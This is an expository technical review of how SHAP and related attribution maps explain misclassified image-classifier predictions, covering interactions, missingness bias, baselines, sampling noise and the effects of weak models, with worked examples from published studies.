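Most research on attribution maps for misclassified images has used methods other than SHAP. In *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used Grad-CAM to study a network that identifies 20 tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of their bark. The network misclassified 88 of 2,149 test photographs. It did worst on lychee, assigning a quarter of the photographs to other species. In the misclassified photographs, the maps for the true and predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark. Ali and colleagues concluded that the network was using the right part of the image but could not tell the species apart.

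They cite a figure of maps as evidence of this overlap. The numbers they give for all 88 errors are average probabilities, 0.55 for the wrong species and 0.20 for the true one, and don't measure the overlap. The overlap is also less informative than it may seem. The network's Grad-CAM maps have only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels of the resized photograph, so they cannot show individual cracks in the bark. The photographers stood 20 to 60 cm from the trunk, so bark would fill much of a typical picture, and two coarse maps could easily overlap on it.

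Even if the two maps overlapped perfectly, they would not show where the error arose, as the two-patch example shows. The same stretch of bark might raise both species' scores, while a single crack or colour within it decided between them. Ali and colleagues recommend higher-resolution images, which would help if the deciding detail is too small for the network to detect. But the maps would look the same if the network had never learned the detail, or if the photograph did not show it. The network most often confused lychee with the mast tree, and Ali and colleagues note that both develop smooth, dark bark that may lack any distinguishing structure at that distance. A difference map with finer cells would better show where the two species' scores diverge.

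In the same study, the true species was the network's second choice in roughly three quarters of the errors. Someone who suspects an error but does not know the true label could therefore map the difference between the top two classes.

*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (Poudel and Veksler, 2026) reports a different pattern in CT scans of lungs. Poudel and Veksler trained three networks to distinguish scans with and without cancer and explained their predictions with LIME. The regions LIME highlighted were mostly inside the lungs when a network was right and mostly outside them, on the chest wall or in the background, when it was wrong. Poudel and Veksler concluded that the errors were systematically linked to which parts of the image the networks relied on.

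The evidence for this is thin. Poudel and Veksler say that all the wrong predictions showed the pattern, but they illustrate it with example maps and do not count how often correct predictions showed it too. The networks' accuracies were 98.61%, 97.91% and 93.75%, and the test set was about a tenth of 1,190 scans, so the three networks together can have made only about a dozen errors. The LIME maps of different networks also correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25, even though their predictions correlated at 0.99 or higher. The shared pattern therefore depends on the broad distinction between inside and outside the lungs.

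The two studies made different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict, although one traces errors to the right part of the image and the other to the wrong part. Ali and colleagues compared the maps of two classes for the same image, while Poudel and Veksler compared wrong predictions with correct ones. With only two classes, the LIME maps for "cancer" and "no cancer" are the same map with the signs reversed, so they necessarily fall on the same regions. A network could easily show both patterns, with the maps for the true and the predicted class both on the chest wall.

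The two studies diagnose the errors differently, but each could be right about its own images. A close-up of a trunk shows little except bark, whereas a CT scan shows a good deal besides lung. The studies also used different attribution methods, and neither tried the other's. Together they do not show that errors generally come from misreading the right region or from using the wrong one.

A map that places importance outside the lungs is also not a reliable warning of an error. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether maps from LIME, SHAP and other methods could detect errors on chest X-rays. It reports that the known weaknesses of such maps extend to detecting errors, and that a map does not always reflect how reliable the decision is. It cites earlier research with a similar result, in which the importance inside the lungs stayed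 largely stable when a classifier moved to a new hospital, while the classifier's confidence became a poorer guide to its accuracy.

### Whether errors are harder to explain faithfully

The studies that measured faithfulness on wrong predictions do not show that errors in general are harder to explain, but the true class of a misclassified image may be harder to explain.

The largest comparison is in *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). PhaseWin is a search method that ranks image regions by their importance to a class. Gu and colleagues tested it against several other attribution methods, but not SHAP, on three image classifiers. For each classifier, they used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and 2,000 misclassified ones, and they explained each error separately for the predicted class and the true class. The insertion score is the average probability of the class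 being explained as regions are added back to a masked image in ranked order. The deletion score is the average probability of that class as the regions are removed. A faithful ranking should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

These are the results for one classifier, CLIP ViT-L/14. The last column compares RISE, which averages a class's probability over thousands of random masks, with a greedy search that adds the most helpful region at each step:

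| Photographs and target class | PhaseWin insertion | PhaseWin deletion | RISE insertion as a share of greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 0.799 | 0.163 | 77% |
| Misclassified, predicted class | 0.642 | 0.071 | 60% |
| Misclassified, true class | 0.429 | 0.024 | 41% |

Explanations of errors score worse on insertion than explanations of correct predictions, and those for the true class score worst, but the order is reversed on deletion. This is probably because both scores average the target class's probability. A classifier usually gives a wrong label a lower probability than a correct one, and gives the true class it rejected a lower probability still. These lower probabilities reduce both scores, even if the rankings are equally good.

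The last column is more informative because it compares two methods on the same images and the same target class. RISE fell further behind the greedy search on misclassified images, particularly when explaining the true class. The other two classifiers showed the same decline, to about 35% and 33%. Gu and colleagues suggest that estimates from random masks become less reliable when the target class's response is weak. If so, the problem could also affect KernelSHAP, which relies on random masks too.

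Another possible explanation is that greedy search, which is designed to do well on insertion and deletion, finds combinations of regions that trigger an unusual response from the classifier. When PhaseWin explained the true class, the highest probability that class reached on a partly masked photograph averaged 0.70, although the classifier had chosen another class for the whole photograph. The photographs may have contained evidence for the true class that other regions outweighed, or some of the maskings may merely have happened to raise its probability. The scores do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

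A different scale can make errors look easier to explain, as the textual explanations of Yamauchi and colleagues show. One of their measures converts the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival into a confidence between 0 and 1. It then moves the network's internal features towards the meaning of a phrase and adds up the gains in confidence over six step sizes. For ResNet-18, the average total was 0.087 in the general sample and 0.250 on misclassified images, and the other four networks also had higher totals on errors. However, a small increase in the lead raises the confidence most when the two classes are tied, about five and a half times as much as at a lead of 3. The top two classes are often nearly tied when the network makes an error, so the higher totals don't necessarily mean more faithful explanations.

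The share of chosen phrases that lowered the predicted class's score instead of raising it does not depend on this scale. In every network, this share was lower on misclassified images than in the general sample. In ResNet-18, it was zero on misclassified images and 6.4% in the general sample. Like the phrases' average influence, this gives no sign that wrong predictions are harder to explain. For the jay labelled as a heron, "wetland habitat" had a total of 0.371 and "bird in motion" had 0.032. These totals track the heron's lead over its closest rival, so they come closer to explaining why the network chose "heron" than a measure of the heron's score alone.

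In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem of scale by stretching every insertion and deletion curve to run from 0 to 1. They studied models that give written answers to questions about images, and compared their method, VTRACE, with seven others. SHAP was not among them, though VTRACE uses a two-player Shapley calculation to divide credit between the image and the text. When they removed or restored parts of both the image and the question, VTRACE was about equally faithful on correct and incorrect answers. Its deletion scores were 0.171 for correct answers and 0.176 for incorrect ones, and its insertion scores were 0.626 and 0.640, slightly better for the incorrect answers.

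When they changed only the image, insertion scores were again similar, at 0.644 for correct answers and 0.636 for incorrect ones, but deletion scores were worse for incorrect answers, at 0.398 compared with 0.333. All eight methods showed this gap in deletion on each of the three question sets that Yuan and colleagues report separately. Since the methods work in different ways, the cause may lie in the answers. If a wrong answer depends a little on many patches, removing the most important ones lowers its probability slowly, even when the ranking is good. The correct and incorrect answers also came from different questions, so the gap may partly reflect the kind of question the models got wrong.

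## When SHAP fits the model poorly

A SHAP map can misdescribe even a highly accurate classifier. SHAP describes the output as a sum of separate patch effects, so the map doesn't separately show effects that depend on combinations of patches. It measures these effects by masking parts of the image, and masking can make a classifier behave strangely. The software also only approximates the SHAP values. If the map of a misclassified image is confusing, a user may wrongly attribute any of these problems to the classifier's weakness.

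### Interactions

Suppose a classifier's output for the target class is 1 when exactly one of two patches is visible and 0 otherwise (an exclusive-or). When the patches are revealed one at a time, the first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0. Each patch adds 1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both SHAP values average to 0. The map is blank, although masking either patch alone would change the output from 0 to 1. The blank map still satisfies the sum rule, because the output is 0 both with everything visible and with everything masked.

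*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) shows how SHAP values could hide discrimination. In its made-up admissions rule, one department admits only women and the other only men. When a woman applies to the men-only department, the SHAP values of gender and department are both 0, even though the rule rejects her and would have admitted a man.

Quite different behaviour can also produce the same map:

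| Pattern | Neither visible | A alone | B alone | Both visible | SHAP values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Masking patch A would lower the output from 1 to 0 if both patches are needed, lower it to 0.5 if each adds half, and leave it at 1 if either patch is enough on its own. Someone investigating a wrong label could therefore cover the reddest patch, see no change, and conclude that the map was wrong about that patch, when the other patch may have been enough to produce the same label.

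Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model that multiplies any number of inputs together. If the inputs are independent and each averages zero, the expected product is zero until every input is known. SHAP then divides the output equally among the inputs, even if one is a thousand times as large as another. They trace the problem to one of Shapley's conditions, that the Shapley values for the sum of two models must equal the sum of the values for each model. This condition makes it valid to subtract one class's map from another's. They quote a game-theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" but "not nearly so innocent" as the other conditions.

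*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with a stricter kind of explanation from logic, a set of features that guarantees the label whatever the other features are. These explanations can differ even when the SHAP maps match. If the label requires both patches, A and B, then only the two together guarantee it, but if either patch is enough, each guarantees it alone. Confirming such an explanation requires showing that no possible content elsewhere in the image would change the label, which is far harder for a photograph than for two patches.

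### Shapley residuals

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues propose a measure of how much a SHAP value leaves out, which they call the Shapley residual. It uses a diagram with one point for every set of patches that could be visible, and a line between any two points that differ by a single patch. For two patches the diagram is a square, and for three it is a cube. The residual of patch $i$ takes three steps to compute:

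1. On each line where patch $i$ appears, write the change in the output. On all other lines, write 0.
2. Choose a value for every point so that the differences along the lines come as close as possible, by least squares, to the numbers from step 1.
3. Subtract those differences from the numbers from step 1.

In symbols,

$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i$$

where $\nabla_i v$ is the list of numbers from step 1, $v_i$ is the set of values from step 2, and $\nabla v_i$ is the list of differences between them. The SHAP value of the patch is the difference in $v_i$ between the point where everything is visible and the point where nothing is. If the patch adds the same amount whatever else is visible, the fit in step 2 is perfect and the residual is zero. All the residuals are zero exactly when the output is a plain sum of separate effects.

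With two patches, each residual's length is half the size of the interaction. The length is 1 for exclusive-or, 0.5 if both patches are needed or if either is enough, and 0 if each patch adds half. The length alone does not show whether both patches are needed or either is enough, because it does not depend on the signs of the residual's entries.

Interactions between features can make the explanation of an accurate model misleading. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree on office sensor data to predict from the light level and the hour whether a room was occupied. It ranked occupied rooms above empty ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.991 out of 1. In one case, with a light level of 320 and an hour of 10, adding the light level before the hour raised the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40, but adding it after the hour lowered the probability from 0.25 to 0.01. The SHAP value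 for light is the average of these changes, +0.16 and −0.24, which is −0.04. A user might conclude that light hardly mattered, but the large residual indicates otherwise.

The exact calculation needs the output for every combination of parts, which limits it to 20 or 30 parts. It can handle an image cut into 16 patches, but not a pixel-level map. Kumar and colleagues did not test the warnings on users, so it is also unclear how well people would use them.

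### Higher-order Shapley values

Another remedy is to give groups of patches values of their own. In the second-order version of the Shapley–Taylor index, each patch gets the effect it has alone, and each pair gets a further value for its joint effect. For the four patterns in the table, the values of A, B and the pair are:

| Pattern | A | B | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | −2 |
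| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All four patterns are now distinct. But the explanation is much longer, with 120 pairs for 16 patches and 306,936 for the pixels of an MNIST digit. Even pairs may not be enough. Enouen and Liu proved for a similar index, Faith-SHAP, that values for groups of up to $k$ parts still mix together the effects of larger groups.

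In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured interactions between pairs of pixels in two image classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for small colour photographs, using 100 images from each collection. For each pair, they compared the effect of masking both pixels with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. The interactions weakened with distance. Pixels on the outline of an object interacted less with their neighbours than pixels inside it did.

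Singhvi and colleagues call the Shapley value "by definition unfaithful" for a nonlinear network. As with Rudin's objection, how much this matters depends on the size of the error, and their results suggest a way to reduce it. If neighbouring pixels interact most, grouping them into patches puts many of the strongest interactions within single patches, so SHAP does not have to split them between patches.

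### The additive-model check

Enouen and Liu proved a more general result, that SHAP values can answer every question about which of a set of possible models we have if and only if none of those models contains interactions. The theorem covers conditional Shapley values, for which two parts of the input that carry the same information also count as interacting. Neighbouring patches of a photograph nearly always share information, so real image classifiers can meet this condition only approximately.

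Earlier critics used impossibility theorems to fault SHAP for failing to show how a model behaves near a given input. Enouen and Liu reply that a single SHAP value describes only one input. A value of 0 for a patch in one image does not mean that the model ignores that patch in other images, and a user can check this by computing values for many images. Enouen and Liu consider interactions the more basic problem because even the complete set of SHAP values is not enough to recover them.

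A practical check based on the theorem is to train an additive model, whose output is a sum of contributions from individual parts of the input, and compare it with the original. If the additive model can match the original's accuracy or predictions, SHAP should describe the original well. If it falls far short, the original probably relies on interactions between parts that SHAP doesn't show.

Enouen and Liu tried this on photographs of birds. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 200 species, and also to recognise the 37 families to which they belong. They then restricted the same type of network so that its output was a sum of contributions from single patches, from 2 × 2 blocks of patches, or from 3 × 3 blocks:

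| Model | Accuracy on species | Accuracy on families |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Sum over single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| Sum over 2 × 2 blocks | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Sum over 3 × 3 blocks | 46.8% | 66.8% |

The single-patch model lost about half the accuracy on species. Larger blocks recovered some of it, but going from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3 barely helped, so much of the remaining loss probably came from interactions between distant patches or among many patches. The SHAP maps of the original and additive models were also visibly different. Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP is a useful first approximation for images but oversimplifies what the network does.

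The gap may overstate the problem, since an additive model can also fail because it is badly designed or hard to train. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that another design might do better. The check also describes a network's behaviour over a collection of images, and a network that generally relies on interactions may still treat a particular image almost additively, or vice versa.

When a network is weak, comparing its accuracy with an additive model's is almost useless for judging whether the two behave alike. If the network labels 30% of sketches correctly, an additive model could also reach 30% without agreeing with it on a single label. It is more informative to train the additive model to reproduce the network's predictions, including the wrong ones, and then test it on new images of the same type. Scores are better targets than labels, because a network that labels almost every sketch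 "spider web" is easy to imitate by label alone. An additive model that reproduces how the network's scores vary from sketch to sketch has captured much more of its behaviour.

Some apparent interactions depend on the scale of the output. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) notes that people rarely check whether effects add up before they compute Shapley values. The paper's method learns an increasing transformation of the output that brings the effects closer to a plain sum. It can handle a pattern such as "either is enough", where the output is the largest of the separate effects rather than their total. No increasing transformation can make exclusive-or additive, because revealing patch B raises the output if patch A is masked and lowers it if A is visible, and the transformation preserves the direction of both changes. The paper develops the method for the importance of features to a whole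 model, not for maps of single images. But the choice between raw scores and probabilities raises the same issue, since effects that add up on one scale can interact on the other.

### Masked images

Masking part of an image can change a network's prediction even when the hidden area is irrelevant. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They compared two networks of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, dividing each photograph into 196 squares and removing some of them. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over a complete image and needs something in place of a missing square, so they blacked the squares out. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which converts each square into a set of numbers called a token. It can process any number of tokens, so they dropped those of the missing squares.

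When some squares of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, the ResNet labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. The transformer either kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug". Across all the photographs, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's predictions stayed spread fairly evenly over the 1,000 classes.

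The ResNet's labels changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first, so the loss of important content cannot be the only cause. They also measured how closely each new label related to the original in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to the photograph, while the transformer's were still related to it.

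Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with several variations:

- **Other fillers.** The average colour of the dataset and randomly chosen colours gave similar results to black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise many objects in a completely blurred photograph, so blurring does not really remove the content.
- **Other shapes and sizes.** The bias was weaker with very large squares but did not disappear. Superpixels did not prevent it either.
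- **Other networks.** Four more convolutional networks showed the same problem. The transformer was less affected than the ResNet even when its missing patches were blacked out, but dropping the tokens worked better.
- **Retraining.** A ResNet trained on images with half of the squares black became much less sensitive to masking.

They then examined how the bias affects LIME explanations. They made LIME maps with eight filler colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the maps agreed little more than random ones would, so the filler colour mattered almost as much as the image. The transformer's maps were identical for all eight colours, but only because dropping tokens requires no filler.

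In the last experiment, Jain and colleagues tested whether LIME maps ranked patches correctly by removing the highest-ranked patches and counting how many predictions changed. They ranked the patches for each network in four ways: by the network's own LIME map, by the map of an identical network trained from a different random start, by the map of the other type of network, and at random. On the ResNet, all four rankings changed the predictions about equally fast, so its own map was no better than chance. On the transformer, its own map worked best, followed by its twin's, while the ResNet's map and the random ranking had little effect. After they retrained the ResNet with black squares, its own map also worked best.

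This does not prove that the original ResNet's maps were wrong. The test itself blacks out patches, so if any black squares are enough to change the label, even a perfect ranking might look no better than chance. The disagreement between filler colours is stronger evidence against the maps because it does not depend on this test. A deletion test on such a network is a poor measure of a map's quality unless it accounts for the effect of the masking.

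### From LIME to SHAP

Jain and colleagues did not test SHAP, but most of their argument applies to KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP differs from LIME mainly in how it weights the masked images, and its weighting does not avoid the bias. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that patch is revealed, taken over every order in which the patches could be revealed. The patch is equally likely to come at any position in the order, so with 196 patches, three quarters of the changes being averaged come from images with at least a quarter of the patches still masked. At that level of masking, the ResNet's changed labels were largely unrelated to the photograph.

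SHAP values depend on changes in the model's output rather than its level, so a constant bias cancels out. A constant bias also cancels out in LIME's regression, but the LIME maps still depended heavily on the filler colour. The bias must therefore vary with which patches are masked, and this kind of bias affects KernelSHAP too.

Partition SHAP is probably also vulnerable, since its first step masks half of the image at once. Masking such large regions may reduce the bias at first, but the method then divides them into smaller ones. DeepSHAP avoids this particular problem because it runs the network only on complete images. Expected gradients uses blends of two images, which are also unlike the images in a normal training set. The LIME results don't show how much these versions of SHAP are affected.

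A masking effect can look exactly like an interaction. Suppose the network gives a high "crossword puzzle" score to a photograph with either half masked, but not to the full photograph or an entirely black image. The score then follows the exclusive-or pattern, even if the network never combines the contents of the two halves. Shapley residuals would also be large, because they are computed from the same masked images. Repeating the calculation with a different filler can help distinguish the two, since an interaction between the contents of two patches is more likely to persist than a masking effect.

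In their 2020 critique, Kumar and colleagues make a similar objection to SHAP for other kinds of data. They describe an attack that exploits this weakness, in which someone builds a model that discriminates illegally on real data but behaves fairly on the artificial data that KernelSHAP generates. SHAP's explanation correctly reflects the fair behaviour, even though the model never behaves that way towards real people.

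### The choice of baseline

The baseline can change a map completely even if the network handles masking perfectly. For a linear model, the SHAP value of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel's brightness, $b_i$ is its brightness in the baseline, and $\beta_i$ is the weight the model gives it. Consider a pencil sketch in which the strokes are black, with a brightness of 0, and the paper is white, with a brightness of 1. One stroke pixel has a weight of −2 and one paper pixel has a weight of 1:

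| Baseline | SHAP value of the stroke pixel | SHAP value of the paper pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −2 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| White | −2 × (0 − 1) = 2 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

For a black sketch on white paper, SHAP assigns all the credit to the strokes if the baseline is white, but to the paper if the baseline is black, because replacing a black stroke with black changes nothing. Both maps are correct, and each explains how the sketch differs from its own baseline. But a user who explained a misclassified sketch with the black baseline that suited photographs might conclude that the network had not used the strokes.

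More realistic fillers, such as inpainting, have a different side effect, which is that they can give credit to parts of the image that the classifier ignores. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) shows that a conditional SHAP value combines a feature's direct effect on the model with an indirect effect, which comes from what the feature implies about features that are still missing. For example, revealing the water around a masked bird might lead an inpainting program to paint a heron in the masked area. The water would then get credit for "heron" even if the classifier ignored the water.

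Michiels and colleagues consider the direct and indirect effects useful for different purposes. A court that wants to know whether a model uses race needs the direct effect. A patient who wants to reduce the risk of a heart attack may also need the indirect effect, since losing weight could lower the heart rate that the model uses. Someone investigating why a classifier mislabelled an image needs the direct effect, as the court does. For this purpose, a more natural filler helps only if it reduces the network's odd behaviour without adding too much information of its own.

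### Correcting for masking

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested SHAP directly in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, and still found it when only some of the relevant patches were visible. But when they blacked out irrelevant patches, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" even when it spared the central patches most likely to contain the tumour. Using a transformer therefore does not guarantee that masking won't bias the predictions if the user blacks out patches instead of dropping their tokens.

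Their correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its output. It multiplies the class scores $z$ by a matrix and adds a constant for each class:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The software chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the unmasked image. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, a separate correction for each amount works better than one correction for all amounts. LIME and SHAP then explain the corrected network as usual.

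On the brain scans, the patches that SHAP ranked highest preserved the original prediction better on their own after the correction than before it. The correction also reduced missingness bias, which Sridhar and colleagues measured by comparing how often the network predicted each class on complete and masked images. It often worked as well as retraining the network or changing its design, and it did not reduce accuracy. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the output.

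The method suits misclassified images in that it uses the network's own predictions as its target, not the true labels, and so does not try to correct the error that the user wants to explain. But the target stays the same even when masking has hidden the tumour. The correction might therefore weaken some real effects of masking along with the false ones. The resulting map also describes the corrected network, so a user should confirm that the original and corrected networks give the image the same wrong label.

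### Sampling noise

Even with no interactions and a perfect filler, SHAP software usually works from a sample. It can, for example, average over a random selection of orders instead of all of them. The typical error, known as the standard error, is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of orders and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the change from one order to another. Because of the square root, four times as many samples halve the noise. The same rule holds approximately for KernelSHAP's random masks and for the random draws of expected gradients. For 196 patches, KernelSHAP's default is 2,440 runs of the classifier, and halving the noise would take about 9,760.

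The noise in a patch's estimated SHAP value depends on how the patch interacts with others. If a patch adds the same amount in every order, a single order gives its exact value. In the exclusive-or example, the change is always 1 or −1, so the standard deviation is 1. With 100 random orders, the standard error is 0.1, and the patch would probably appear faintly red or blue although its true value is 0. In the office experiment, the light level raised the prediction by 0.16 in one order and lowered it by 0.24 in the other. A patch with these two effects equally often would have a standard error of 0.02 after 100 orders, half the size of its true value of −0.04.

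On a map with hundreds of pixels, such errors produce scattered red and blue specks. The plot usually scales its colours to the largest value in the map, which can make the specks look more important than they are. A second run with different random samples should move the specks that come from noise and leave the real pattern in place.

Two runs can agree and still both have a large error. Kumar and colleagues note that the error of a partial calculation has no provable limit without further assumptions. If revealing a patch changes the output in only 1% of orders, a sample of 50 orders has about a 60% chance of including none of those orders. The patch's estimated SHAP value would then be 0, and so would its apparent error, because the sample would contain no variation.

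### Coarse regions

Grouping pixels into regions reduces the number of model runs but hides detail. If Partition SHAP gives a final region of 32 × 32 pixels a value of 0.32, each pixel gets an equal share of about 0.0003. But the whole effect may come from a detail of 4 × 4 pixels, such as the tip of a beak, and each of those pixels should then get 0.02. Opposite effects can also cancel. If one detail in a region contributes 0.30 and another contributes −0.25, the region has a value of only 0.05, provided the two do not interact.

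Dividing one region differently can even change the SHAP values of other regions. Kumar and colleagues, in the 2020 critique, prove this by adding an exact copy of one feature to a model, and a similar thing happens with image patches. Suppose the output is 0.60 if patch A, patch B or both are visible, and 0 otherwise. Each patch has a SHAP value of 0.30. If B is then cut into two halves, each of which is enough to produce 0.60 alone, the three parts are interchangeable and each gets 0.20. The value of A has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20 and the total for B has risen from 0.30 to 0.40, although neither the image nor the classifier has changed.

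No region size is ideal. Smaller regions can show a deciding detail, but they require more runs, split up pixels that interact strongly, and create the patterns of small black squares that misled the ResNet. Larger regions reduce these problems but may be too coarse to explain the error. If the main features of a map persist when the size or position of the regions changes, they are less likely to come from the grid.

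### The DeepSHAP shortcut

DeepSHAP also introduces error by combining the multipliers of the network's components as if the network were linear between them. For example, a unit might receive a signal of 1 from each of two patches, A and B, and 0 from each in the reference image. The unit multiplies A's signal by 3, adds B's signal, subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive or 0 otherwise.

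With A alone, the result is 3 − 3 = 0. With B alone, it is 1 − 3 = −2, so the output is again 0. With both, it is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. Both patches are needed for a nonzero output, so each has an exact SHAP value of 0.5.

DeepSHAP compares only the complete image with the reference. The sum inside the unit rises by 4 and the output rises by 1, so the multiplier for this step is ¼. Multiplying it by the two weights gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. These values also add up to 1, so the software's check of the sum rule would not detect the error.

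More background images would reduce the random variation from the choice of references, but they would not remove this error, which recurs whenever the same reference signals appear. A user can check for this error by dividing the image into a few large patches, computing their exact SHAP values with the same background images, and comparing these with the DeepSHAP totals for the same patches. The exact calculation requires masked images, so a disagreement could come from either the DeepSHAP shortcut or the network's response to masking.

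## What a weak model does to a SHAP map

Even if SHAP describes a classifier accurately, a weak classifier can have confusing SHAP maps. What they look like should depend on why the classifier is weak:

| Weakness | Typical output | Expected SHAP map |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Probability spread over several classes | Small total, with few strong areas |
| Reliance on a misleading cue | High probability for one class | Large total, mostly on the cue |
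| Unfamiliar data type | Anything from an even spread to near certainty | No single pattern |

An undertrained network has learned only rough differences between the classes, so its predicted probabilities change little when the image is revealed. Under the sum rule, the SHAP values add up to that change, so their total is also small.

A network that relies on a misleading cue can be accurate in training and fail once the cue no longer matches the class. In the experiments of Dembinsky and colleagues, one such cue was a coloured square in the corner of a picture of clothing. If a shirt came with the square that usually marked trousers, such a network might predict "trousers" with high confidence, and a faithful map would be red on the square. The map would look tidy even though the network had failed. A cue such as the picture's overall tint would be harder to spot because its credit would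 spread across the whole image.

*Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) found that attribution maps can reveal both focused and diffuse biases in training data but sometimes mislead. In its cat-versus-dog task, the networks relied mainly on the features of one class. The maps for the other class still overlapped well with the relevant part of the picture, but altering the highlighted areas did not confirm that the networks used them.

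The effect on the map is hardest to predict when the data is unfamiliar. A network trained on photographs may detect no familiar features in a sketch and spread its probability across classes, or it may respond strongly to a few lines that resemble a spider web. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* shows that the effect can vary even among chest X-rays. The study trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. It measured how strongly each Grad-CAM map concentrated on the chest, allowing for the chest's share of the picture. At Stanford, the convolutional network's maps became less concentrated for five of six findings, while the vision transformer's became more concentrated overall.

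Some failures on unfamiliar data would not show in a SHAP map. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected under 1% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases, compared with 42% at the hospital that supplied its training data. It still tended to score X-rays with edema above those without it, but the cut-off for reporting edema no longer suited the scores. A SHAP map explains the score and does not involve the cut-off.

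### A strong and a weak network on MNIST

The misread 0 comes from *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, which compares two digit networks, one with 97% accuracy and one with 87%. Many of the stronger network's maps were easy to read. For a 1, both the vertical stroke and the blank space around it raised the probability of 1. For an 8, the blank space inside the top loop and on either side of the narrow waist mattered most. One of two examples of a 2 was also clear, but in the other the most vivid map was for 7, the network's second choice. The article compares this to a network working harder to reject the 7 than to recognise the 2.

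For the misread 0, the weaker network gave 5 and 0 probabilities of about 0.27 each, and its third choice was 8. The map for 8 was red over the top and bottom of the digit, which resemble the two loops of an 8, and blue over the empty middle, where the strokes of an 8 would meet. In the map for 0, that same empty middle counted in favor of 0. These two maps were readable even though the network got the image wrong, and only the map for 5, which had few red pixels, was hard to explain.

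The article then showed the maps of many test digits in one plot per network. In the stronger network's plot, every image had clear red areas in the map of at least one class. The weaker network's plot was mainly grey. One question the article raises is whether someone who had the maps but not the true labels could use such a difference to judge a network's accuracy.

### Why the weaker network's plot was grey

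SHAP draws each map over a faint grey copy of the digit and makes values near zero almost transparent. A plot therefore looks grey when most of its SHAP values are small compared with the most strongly coloured ones.

How small they must be depends on whether the maps explain probabilities or raw scores. The article describes red pixels as raising the probability of a class, and its code is adapted from SHAP's sample code for PyTorch. In SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example*, the network's last layer is softmax, so the SHAP values add up on the probability scale. The article's values are almost certainly on that scale too.

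With a balanced set of background images, each of the ten digits has a base value of about 0.10. By the sum rule, the SHAP values in the map for the predicted 5 then add up to 0.27 − 0.10 = 0.17. If a network gives its answer a probability of 0.97, the values in the map for that answer add up to 0.87, about five times as much.

The difference is smaller across all ten maps, where the totals are about two and a half times as large for the confident answer as for the misread 0. For the misread 0, the maps for 5 and 0 each total about 0.17, and the other eight together total −0.34. For the confident answer, one map totals 0.87 and the other nine together total −0.87. These figures are approximate because the article's background set was small and only roughly balanced.

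A map can be vivid even when its total is small. If one area adds 0.60 and another takes away 0.43, the total is only 0.17, but both areas are vivid. Similar cancellation may explain the vivid map for 7 on the image of a 2. The strokes that a 2 shares with a 7 would raise the probability of 7, and the stroke along the bottom would lower it, so the total could be close to zero.

The colours in two SHAP plots are also hard to compare, because each plot has its own colour range. SHAP's plotting code, as listed on the website of the software security company Snyk, takes the absolute SHAP values of all the images in a plot and gives the strongest colour to values at or above the 99.9th percentile. If every value for the weaker network were a fifth of the corresponding value for the stronger one, the two plots would look identical.

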